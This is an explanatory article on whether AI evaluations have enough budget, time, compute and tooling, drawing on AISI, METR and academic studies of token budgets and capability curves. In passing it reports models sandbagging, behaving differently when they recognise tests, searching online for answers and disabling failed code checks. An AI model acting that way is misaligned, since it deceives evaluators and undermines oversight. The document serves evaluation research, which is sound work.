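# How to measure whether an AI evaluation or safety process has enough budget, time, compute and tooling

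## What counts as enough resources for an evaluation or safety process?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can get it to do despite its safeguards. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and governments and independent organisations run their own. The results inform decisions about release, security and regulation, but they depend on the testers' budget, time, compute and tools. If a test ends too soon, a model that has a dangerous skill may score as low as one that lacks it.

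The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers set a token budget, which caps how many tokens (units of text ranging from single characters to whole words) a model may read and write in one attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, readers would have seen only failures and could not have told whether the models lacked the ability or the testers had cut them off.

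Tokens are the usual measure of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. In a test like this one, the model also works through a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Elicitation means trying to draw out a model's best performance, for instance by rewriting prompts, improving the scaffold, training the model further or raising the budget.

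The Last Ones is a capability evaluation, which measures how well a model performs a set of tasks. Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving a user. In safeguard evaluations, or red-teaming, testers look for ways around the protections a developer has added. Safety processes, such as risk assessment, incident review and repeated safeguard testing, are ongoing work that keeps risk down, with no final score or end date.

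### The resources

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an independent auditor of an AI company would need. The requirements include much more than compute, and most also apply to a developer's own testers.

| Resource | What it provides | What a shortage can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The other resources, within limits | Fewer tasks, fewer repeats of each task |
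| Skilled staff | Subject knowledge, scaffold building, reading of logs | Faults in the test that nobody notices |
| Calendar time | Design, runs, analysis, follow-up questions | Re-runs after a fix or a model update |
| Compute | Longer attempts, more attempts, verification | Solutions that come late in a run |
| Tooling | Scaffolds, isolated test environments, graders, log viewers | Scores that mean what they appear to mean |
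| Access | Model versions without safeguards, model internals, incident reports, staff interviews | Knowledge of the worst case if safeguards fail |

More of one resource only partly makes up for a shortage of another. A tester can allow 50 million tokens and still learn little if a turn limit or timeout ends the run first. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) that such limits can make performance appear to level off when more compute would still have helped. Tooling can impose similar limits. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the sites' own rate limits stopped models from completing tasks in WebArena, a test in which models operate websites.

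Compute is not always the main expense. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security firm Irregular, reports that runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,500 per model. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lightest kind of independent audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, though they call this estimate very uncertain. The two figures cover different work, but they suggest that an evaluation can have plenty of tokens and still have too few people.

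For a safety process, the amounts in the table matter less than whether they keep up with the work. Brundage and colleagues propose basing how often something is checked on how fast it changes. Governance and safety culture might need a deep review once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or an incident should trigger its own review, and the behaviour of a live system needs continuous automated monitoring. Five incident reviewers may therefore be enough in one quarter and fall far behind in the next on the same budget, because the company has released two more products.

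### Enough for which claim?

Whether a budget is sufficient depends on what the result has to support. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of governments that includes the UK, the US, Japan and the EU. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), tells evaluators to settle their purpose first because it "shapes every decision that follows".

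A buyer who wants a rough ranking of four models needs a common set of tasks, a common grader, equal budgets and enough tasks to distinguish real differences from chance. The ranking may still be useful even if all four models could score higher with more effort, but it is only rough because newer models tend to gain more from extra compute than older ones. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose but suit organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

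Claims about a threshold are more demanding. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a company's safety policy calls for stronger protections at 20%, testing with only the smaller budget would lead the company to wrongly conclude that it doesn't need them.

An evaluation needs the most resources when it has to support a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works through such a claim for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In this one, the argument is that the model cannot give an attacker meaningful help. How much effort testers must put into eliciting the model's abilities depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough for a novice, but for a well-resourced state,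 testers should try the best techniques available, including tools, scaffolds and extra training on relevant examples. They should keep revising these until no spurious failures remain and further work brings diminishing returns. Because a state might still have a private collection of software vulnerabilities that the testers lack, the template sets the danger threshold conservatively, so that the conclusion holds even if the model has some undiscovered ability.

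At least one developer has written this principle into its own safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy's rule that elicitation resources should be extrapolated to those of the relevant attackers, and gives it 75% on that criterion. It lost marks because the policy does not state what resources the developer assumes attackers to have, so an outsider cannot check whether the testing matched them. Performance on small budgets is also worth measuring because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, it indicates what a poorly funded attacker could do.

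The same effort can be ample for one claim and almost worthless for another. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates what a tester learns when 520 harmful prompts produce no harmful answers. This result multiplies the odds that the model's rate of harmful answers is 0.5% rather than 1% by nearly 14, but it multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only about 1.3.

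Brundage and colleagues base their audit scheme on this relation between effort and conclusion. Their lowest assurance level takes a few weeks to a few months and relies largely on what the company tells the auditor. It can support a statement that testers found no sign of a given danger in three weeks of access, but it cannot detect deliberate concealment or capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation. Ruling out concealment requires their highest level, which includes continuous verification of hardware and records. They consider that level infeasible at present.

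Some claims cannot be established with one kind of test, however many resources testers put into it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the situational awareness and stealth needed to work covertly against its developers. The reviewers objected that the company had not ruled out sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance by the model. They also found the awareness tests narrow, and the stealth tests less independent of one another than their number suggested. In their view, tests of outward behaviour are not enough on their own to support a high-stakes decision. Running the same tests with ten times as many tokens would not resolve these objections.

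Evaluators therefore need to report the testing conditions with each score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, treats a capability claim as a claim only about the tested configuration unless it explains how the capability was elicited.

### Three kinds of measure

Input indicators record the money, staff, days, compute and tools that testers used. They are easy to collect, and an organisation can publish them without revealing its test questions. Sometimes they are enough to reject a conclusion, such as when someone offers a 10-million-token attempt at The Last Ones as proof that a model can't complete it. They cannot establish that a budget was large enough, because the amount needed varies by task. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models up to 10 million tokens per attempt on two benchmarks. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, all six had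 stopped improving by 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, which tests tasks at a computer's command line, all six were still improving at the 10-million-token cap.

That comparison is a sufficiency test, a check of whether more resources would have changed the result. Testers most often do this by plotting performance against the compute allowed, which gives a capability curve. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, AISI treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has flattened, more compute of the same kind would probably have added little.

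This can resolve the difficulty with The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues used runs capped at 100 million tokens and counted how many of the exercise's 32 steps each model completed, so that failed attempts were still informative. Three of the five models were still improving at the cap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newest, Mythos Preview, had also levelled off, but after completing most of the steps. A simpler check is to count the attempts that ended because the tokens ran out. When models received no feedback on their answers, this happened in about a third of attempts on TerminalBench and in none on HealthBench.

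A sufficiency test covers only the resource that the testers varied. If performance stays flat as tokens increase, a better scaffold or another prompt might still raise it, and McFadyen and colleagues describe their own flat results as properties of their set-up. Staff and time are harder to vary than tokens. A team can rerun a model overnight with double the tokens, but it cannot easily repeat a month of expert red-teaming with twice as many experts.

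Outcome signs are failures of an evaluation or process that later work reveals. AISI has published an example from its own work on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. AISI had estimated that the time horizon of leading models on cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. That estimate used a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI said at the time might be too low. When AISI estimated the trend again with 50 million tokens, for models from the past year, it was about 60% steeper. In a safety process, the equivalent sign is an incident that an earlier review should have caught.

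Outcome signs are the most direct evidence of a shortfall, but they appear after people have acted on the result. A laboratory without any may have tested well, or it may never have gone back to check. After a miss, someone still has to work out whether the cause was the budget, the staff or a broken tool.

### The direction of error

Too little effort usually makes a model look safer than it is. Testers miss things the model can do in a capability evaluation, and they overrate the protections in a safeguard evaluation because nobody tried the attack that would have worked. Kaur stresses that a measured rate of harmful answers depends on the testers' procedure, their scoring rule, the threat they had in mind and how they sampled, as well as on the model, so an unskilled red team can report a low rate for a weakly protected model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International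 AI Safety Report*, add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This is especially a problem for propensity evaluations, since a model that recognises a crude test may behave better in it than in real use.

Faulty tools can also lower scores. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites broken grading code in OSWorld, a test of computer use, that caused a 28% underestimate of performance on the Chrome browser section. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test records that found refusals and faults in tool use, either of which can look like inability if only the scores are reported. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises evaluators to first suspect a broken task or grader when the pass rate is 0% over many attempts.

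Poor checking can also inflate a score. On the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service test, Zhu and colleagues found that a program returning empty answers succeeded on 38% of tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 35%. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, and the grader counted empty answers as correct refusals. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving anything. Models also find such loopholes on their own. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists cases of models searching for the answers online and disabling the checks that their code had failed. It also warns testers against tuning prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, because this makes extra elicitation look more productive than it was.

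A generous set-up can also overstate a model's usefulness by giving it feedback it wouldn't get in real use. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Resubmission added 9 percentage points when the models got no feedback and 25 when the software told them whether each answer was right. Someone with a real research question has no answer key, so the larger gain overstates how much the model would help them. But the feedback is realistic for an attacker who can try an exploit and see whether it works.

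More compute does not always help. On HealthBench, some models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a tester who graded the last answer would have recorded a lower score than one who graded the best. Because errors can raise or lower a score, a reader cannot correct a doubtful result by adding a safety margin. If a short budget lowers the score and a lax grader raises it, the two errors may partly cancel, and the final score will not show which was larger.

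## How much do measured capabilities change when the compute budget rises?

Until late 2025, raising the compute budget probably did little to raise measured capabilities. Models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long tasks, so most of the extra compute went to failed steps. In March 2026 AISI and Irregular reported that this was no longer true for cyber tasks, starting with models released around November 2025. Results from later studies in other fields vary much more. A tenfold increase in tokens changes some scores a great deal and others hardly at all, and in a few experiments the models did worse.

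### Cyber tasks

For the March study, AISI and Irregular each ran older and newer models on a subset of their own private cyber tasks, with far larger compute budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where in each turn the model acts once and sees the result. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so both groups used software to keep long runs going. AISI used compaction, which replaces the older parts of a run with a summary.

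Success rates rose for all the models, and more for the newer ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In the 71-task version of the suite that AISI researchers used later, 8% would be about six tasks, too few to support firm conclusions. AISI warns that its samples are large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

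Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 10 to 50 million tokens should therefore add about as much as going from 2 to 10 million did, but it takes 40 million extra tokens instead of 8 million. If this pattern holds, each further point takes more tokens than the last, and the curve has no natural stopping point.

AISI found the same pattern on much longer exercises in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. The attack on the corporate network (The Last Ones) has 32 steps, and the attack on the industrial control system has 7. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The 59% is almost certainly a relative gain, because 59 percentage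 points would mean about 19 extra steps out of 32 on average, and the best single run of any model reached only 22. An operator can get this improvement without technical skill by paying for more tokens.

Changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the budget. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate exercise, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. That is almost a sixfold increase, while ten times the tokens gave at most 1.6 times the performance. On the industrial network, the most recent models tested averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had completed that exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier failures on the industrial network therefore look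 like limits of the models at the time.

### Software, mathematics, general knowledge and medicine

In July, AISI published results from seven benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues give the full design. They ran three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 on five non-cyber benchmarks, using the same scaffold throughout and making five attempts at each task under each of two feedback conditions. Caps ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens. Models could submit up to 999 answers, unless they began repeating themselves. For the other two benchmarks, both cyber, the researchers reused data AISI had already collected. The July cyber results therefore extend the analysis of the spring results but do not independently confirm them.

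According to AISI's summary, raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software engineering benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the cap was 5 million, the gain was about 22%. That 22% must be relative rather than in percentage points, because McFadyen and colleagues report a total gain of only 11.9 points on that benchmark between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. The models ended at about 42% on average, so a relative gain of 22% is 7 or 8 points. The software figure is probably relative too, which would make it around 13 points.

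The paper also compares each benchmark's usual published budget with the largest budget tested. In this table, "still rising" means performance was improving by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain in points | Models still rising at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
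| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About half |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The software rows differ from the 25% gain because they start from a different token budget. Published tests of TerminalBench limit time instead of tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues estimate that these limits correspond to about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens. They measured their 1.3-point gain from the top of that range. Testers using these benchmarks miss a lot by stopping at 1 million tokens but little by stopping at 7 million.

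The two large gains also warrant some caution. Both are averages, and the spread between models is nearly as large as the gain (11.7 ± 11.0 and 11.9 ± 10.4). The FrontierMath result rests on only twelve problems, all from the public set, which may have been in newer models' training data.

When newer models outperformed older ones at large budgets, it was mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved tasks more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues counted the tasks that each model solved at least twice in repeated attempts, and this count rose with each generation on all six benchmarks they analysed this way. Newer models used fewer tokens on only four of the six. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

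### Time horizons

The budget affects time horizons most. AISI estimated that the best models available in mid-2026 had a time horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. With the same increase in tokens, another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Twenty times the tokens thus made the horizon six or seven times as long.

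The 14-hour estimate is the least reliable of these numbers. In May, according to AISI, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six tasks took 8 hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is beyond anything it has tested. Mythos Preview had already completed those six tasks on every attempt with the small budget. AISI said then that it kept the 2.5-million cap partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate a horizon. The July estimate comes from a statistical model that allows for attempts cut short by the cap. This makes an estimate possible, but it doesn't make up for the lack of longer tasks. METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on mostly software tasks, has a similar limit. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

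A larger budget also makes progress appear faster. AISI found a 60% steeper trend with the larger cap, but that figure compares two budgets for the same recent models, so it doesn't apply to the institute's older estimate of 4.7 months per doubling. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...* puts the doubling times at 40 to 50 days with the large budget and 67 to 91 days with the small one. Even 91 days is far shorter than 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already exceeded the earlier trend on the small budget. Better models therefore account for a good part of the difference from the older estimate, and larger budgets account for the rest.

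### Why a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first

A token cap lowers scores more on long tasks, which need more tokens, so it harms these estimates more than a uniform drop in scores would. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. Even this minimum rose with task length, which suggests that longer tasks require at least some of the extra tokens.

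The relationship is a power law. If a task takes a person *h* hours, a model needs roughly

*T* = *c* × *h*^α

tokens, where *c* is a constant and the exponent α sets how fast the need grows. AISI reports a fitted exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. If that is α, a task twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. But AISI does not state which quantity it raised to that power, and its own examples fit better the other way round, with human time growing as the 0.7 to 1.0 power of tokens. It gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. On that reading, a task twice as long needs between 2 and 2.7 times as many tokens. The difference would matter a lot to anyone budgeting for a week-long task.

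The argument about caps requires only that longer tasks need more tokens. If a task of *L* hours needs *cL*^α tokens, the longest task a model can finish with a budget of *B* tokens is about (*B*/*c*)^(1/α) hours. Suppose a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens and the need rises in proportion to length. A cap of 2.5 million tokens then doesn't affect the one-hour task but stops a ten-hour task an eighth of the way through. The tester records a failure even if the model could have finished the task with more tokens.

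To estimate a time horizon, testers fit a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. Failures caused by a budget cap occur mainly on the longest tasks, so they lower that end of the curve and make the estimated horizon too short. They mostly affect the newest models. An older model would have failed a ten-hour task on any budget, while a newer model that could have completed it fails because of the cap. Applying the same cap to every model can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

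If human time grows as the 0.7 to 1.0 power of tokens, as AISI's figures suggest, twenty times the budget should bring tasks 8 to 20 times as long within reach. AISI's estimate of the horizon grew about sevenfold, slightly below that range. The shortfall makes sense if models also fail some long tasks for reasons that more tokens cannot fix.

The power law is still a rough guide. AISI describes the scatter around it as significant and has tested it only on cyber and software tasks. The data also include only tasks that some model solved, so they omit any task that needs more tokens than testers have ever allowed. As a sign that such tasks exist, AISI points to MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens there, on work that would take a human engineer weeks.

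### Where more compute did not help

METR ran one of the few direct tests in which a larger token budget had almost no effect. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools would get better results than METR's own simpler scaffolds, and found that they did not for the two models tested. Claude Opus 4.5's performance with Anthropic's tool had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR ran the model again with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

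This result comes from one model with one scaffold, but it agrees with what McFadyen and colleagues found on SWE-Bench Pro, where nearly doubling a budget of 16 million tokens added 0.3 points. It also conflicts less with AISI's cyber results than it seems to, because METR started from 8 million tokens, more than three times the small budget in AISI's comparison. If hour-long software tasks need a few million tokens, most of METR's tasks may already have had enough, and the tasks the model still failed may have been beyond its ability.

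Opinion inside METR is less settled than this result might suggest. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by joelbkr of METR, reports that the team expected performance on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, to level off as it added compute, but performance kept rising. Performance within a single attempt usually does level off. The gains came from making more attempts and keeping the best, which works on RE-Bench because the model can see its score as it goes. The post argues that many other benchmarks understate models' capabilities in a similar way, but says METR does not yet know where the limits of adding tokens are.

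*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest negative result. Li and colleagues tested five models at several budgets on General AgentBench, a benchmark they built that mixes search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks and offers the model tools for all of them at once. The model started each task afresh at each budget, and if it tried to finish early, the software told it to carry on. Most models improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, and some fluctuated or declined from the start. Models often failed on a longer budget at tasks they had solved on a shorter one. Li and colleagues blame the growing record of earlier steps, which interferes with the model's reasoning, and randomness between runs.

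They also tried asking the model to summarise its progress and giving it feedback from a stronger model. The feedback raised scores, but with either method they still levelled off or declined. In a worked example, the open model Qwen3-235B improved measurably on search tasks up to a budget of 112,000 tokens, but not beyond that.

Those 112,000 tokens are not comparable with AISI's millions. Li and colleagues measure the length of the conversation in front of the model, while AISI counts everything the model reads and writes over the whole run. A conversation that never grows past 128,000 tokens can still add up to millions as the model rereads it. More importantly, AISI's scaffold compacts the conversation when it gets too long, and the run continues. Li and colleagues deliberately left out methods that shrink the history because they wanted to study what happens as it grows. Their plateau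 is therefore good evidence about models working through a long, uncut record, but weaker evidence about models with compaction.

The two groups also score differently. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved from the first correct submission, whatever the model submits afterwards, so their curves can flatten but never fall. Li and colleagues' curves can fall because a model loses the point if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Each rule suits a different use. An attacker can stop once an exploit works, so the first success counts, but a patient asking a medical question gets the model's final answer.

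Accuracy can also fall when a model reasons for too long about a single question. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models (32 billion parameters each) on 60 problems from a mathematics competition. They controlled how long the models reasoned by adding "Wait" when a model tried to stop early and cutting it off at the limit. The better model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, scored 28.2% with 500 tokens, 53.8% with 8,000 and 55.8% with 12,000, then fell to 54.9% with 16,000. On 198 science questions, it peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000. In a separate set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, accuracy peaked at around 1,500 tokens on the easiest problems and around 8,000 on the hardest.

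The flattening in these results is more convincing than the decline. A drop of 0.9 points on 60 problems is about half a problem. The paper's counts of changed answers are also hard to reconcile with its scores. Beyond 8,000 tokens, it records 61 changes from right to wrong and only 43 from wrong to right. That should have lowered the score, but accuracy was slightly higher at 16,000 tokens than at 8,000. A reading of 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong is more credible. In about two-thirds of them, the model had explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. McFadyen and colleagues saw similar behaviour in much stronger models on HealthBench.

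Two recent papers suggest why long runs go wrong. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that models rarely recovered once they had gone wrong. Some of that fall may come from later steps being harder. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a different problem in CORAL, a system that keeps models working on research tasks for long periods. When a model stops, CORAL restarts it from the same conversation, including the part where it decided to stop, so a model given more compute mostly repeats that decision.

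### When extra compute helps

AISI finds that extra compute helps most when a model can test its own work, for instance by running code, and least when feedback is weak or missing. This is the clearest pattern across these studies, and the results on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam fit it. On FrontierMath, where models could run code, larger budgets raised scores by 11.4 points when nobody told the models whether their answers were right and by 11.9 points when the software did. On Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools, the gain was 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 points with it. Since scores rose by 8.3 points even without tools or feedback, the ability to check answers cannot fully explain the gains.

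Models can also perform better when they have more chances to gather evidence. *Proof of Time* (2026) tested how well models judge scientific ideas when they can look through a fixed collection of background material. Most models improved substantially when the limit rose from 15 messages to 50, although OpenAI's models levelled off earlier than Anthropic's.

Scores also depend on whether the compute goes into one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared spending the full budget on a single attempt with splitting it across ten, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the share solved from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, where they counted any score above the median as a success, it rose from 50% to 78%. On the three benchmarks with tools, it rose only 3 to 6 points, because each attempt needs a lot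 of tokens to make progress. The newest models gained least from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of them did slightly worse.

So HealthBench scores are flat only for a single long attempt. But part of the gain from ten attempts may come from grading errors. The automated grader was often too generous or too harsh by more than 0.2 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average, but the errors do not fully cancel when a tester keeps the best of ten scores, because that favours scores that were too generous.

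Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the ten. In Li and colleagues' experiments, going from one attempt to four raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer by about half, but the models could not reliably pick out the correct answer, even with voting or head-to-head comparison. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge generally worked worse than letting each model judge its own answers. A tester with an answer key, or an attacker who can try each result, gets the full benefit of repeated attempts, while an ordinary user gets only some of it.

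Finally, the model has to be able to use a long run, and this ability is changing quickly. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes some models that improve with compute only up to the most they used per task in training, and others that keep improving beyond that point. Tillman thinks the ability to keep improving is recent, that developers are still learning to produce it, and that it makes dangerous capabilities much harder to evaluate. If that is right, the budget at which a 2025 model stops improving is a poor guide to the budget needed to evaluate a model from late 2026.

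### How strong the case is in each field

The evidence that small compute budgets undermine results is strongest for cyber tasks. AISI and Irregular found the effect on separate sets of tasks, and AISI found it again on a far longer exercise. All ten models tested on the 71-task suite were still improving at 50 million tokens, so failing a hard cyber task at 2.5 million or even 10 million tokens is very weak evidence that a model cannot do it. Nobody has established how large a budget would be enough, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that some evaluations of leading models now need hundreds of millions of tokens.

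For software engineering, the effect of a larger budget depends on the length of the task. One million tokens is too few even for ordinary benchmark tasks. About 8 to 16 million seems to have been enough to show most of what models up to early 2026 could do on them, though TerminalBench scores were still rising slowly. For projects that would take a person weeks, the little evidence there is points to budgets of a billion tokens.

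Larger compute budgets produce large average gains in mathematics and on expert questions, but the gains vary widely between models, and one of the two averages comes from only twelve problems. It is reasonable to suspect that a low score from a small budget understates a model's ability in these areas, though nobody knows by how much. The evidence from medical conversations goes against this suspicion, because letting a single attempt on HealthBench run past 16,000 tokens barely raised the model's score.

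None of these studies tested dangerous biological or chemical capabilities, how models tend to behave, or how well their safeguards hold. Larger budgets may well matter for those evaluations, especially where a model can check its own progress, but for now that is an extrapolation from cyber and software tasks.

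## How can an evaluator tell whether the compute budget was large enough?

The budget a model needs differs between fields and tends to grow with each model generation, so evaluators have to check it in each evaluation. Several of the checks require no extra runs, only records of how many tokens each run used, whether it succeeded and why it ended.

### Was performance still rising at the cap?

For the slope test, an evaluator fits a line to success rates at different budgets:

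success = *a* + *b* × log₂(budget)

Here *b* is the number of percentage points that each doubling of the budget adds. If *b* is still clearly above zero near the cap, the runs stopped too early to show the best the model can do.

In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The next doubling, to 100 million tokens, should raise success to about 35%, but it takes 50 million more tokens per attempt, whereas the first took only 2 million. At the same rate, the model would need about 660 million tokens per attempt to succeed half the time.

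The line cannot hold at every budget, because it gives a success rate slightly below zero at 1 million tokens and above 100% at very large budgets. A line fitted to the whole range can also hide a plateau. If success climbs from 5% to 30% by 10 million tokens and then stays at 30% up to 50 million, *b* is still positive.

McFadyen and colleagues get around this by looking only at the last doubling before the cap:

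slope at cap = [success(cap) − success(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain per doubling of tokens by log₁₀(2) converts it into points per tenfold increase. They describe remaining growth below 1 point per tenfold increase as weak. AISI's hypothetical model would gain about 18 points.

A threshold of one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget is equivalent to 0.3 points over the last doubling, so a few runs can decide the result. AISI's suite of 71 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, gives 355 runs, each worth 0.28 points. Two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to change the verdict from "levelled off" to "still rising", and on the twelve FrontierMath problems one success is enough. Evaluators should therefore give an uncertainty range with the slope, especially when the slope is close to the threshold.

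An evaluator doesn't need separate runs for each budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which several governments took runs capped at 2.5 million and 5 million tokens and worked out how they would have scored under lower caps. A run counted as a success at a given cap only if it had succeeded using no more than that many tokens.

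This shortcut assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a lower cap. METR (2026) points out that someone who expects to work for a week may choose a different strategy from someone who has a day. It recommends telling models their budget, but says nobody knows how much difference this makes. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports that showing the model its remaining tokens after every tool call did not significantly change how often it succeeded (12 of 16 runs against 14 of 24), but samples that small could easily miss a real effect.

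### How many runs ended at the cap?

A run that reaches the cap doesn't show whether the model would have succeeded a minute later, much later or never. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. The survival time of a patient who is still alive at the end of a five-year medical trial is also right-censored, because the researchers know only that the patient survived for at least five years.

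Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, asked a small open model several times for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One run gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens. Another gave 353, which is wrong, after 3,032. A third was still checking small primes when it reached the cap of 4,096. Scoring the third run as a failure would group it with the second, although the third had made no decisive mistake.

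Leaving out unfinished runs also distorts the success rate. Suppose 100 runs produce 40 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 50 that reach the token cap. The success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts the unfinished runs as failures and 80% if the evaluator leaves them out. With unlimited tokens, it could be between 40% and 90%. The 80% figure is misleading because the runs that finish early tend to be the easier ones, and the mix of finished runs changes as the cap rises.

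Jiang and colleagues instead estimate three probabilities at each budget: that the model has answered correctly, that it has answered incorrectly, and that it is still working. The three add up to one. An unfinished run counts only as evidence that finishing takes longer than the cap. The method gives estimates for any budget up to the cap, but not beyond it.

An interrupted run is censored in this sense only if the reason it stopped had nothing to do with how well the model was doing. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore accepts runs that hit a limit fixed in advance. It excludes runs that ended because the model produced output the software could not read, since that is a failure by the model. By the same reasoning, a run that an evaluator stops because the model looks stuck can't be treated as censored, since the decision to stop it depended on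 how the model was doing.

The share of censored runs also limits how much a larger cap could help. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs with feedback, the software stopped a model as soon as it gave a fully correct answer, so every run that used up its tokens was unsolved. On TerminalBench, 65.8% of runs succeeded and 13.2% ran out of tokens, so a larger cap could have raised the score to 79% at most. On SWE-Bench Pro, 68.7% succeeded and only 0.3% ran out, so the most it could have reached was 69%. Nearly all the other failed runs there ended because the model kept submitting the same answer.

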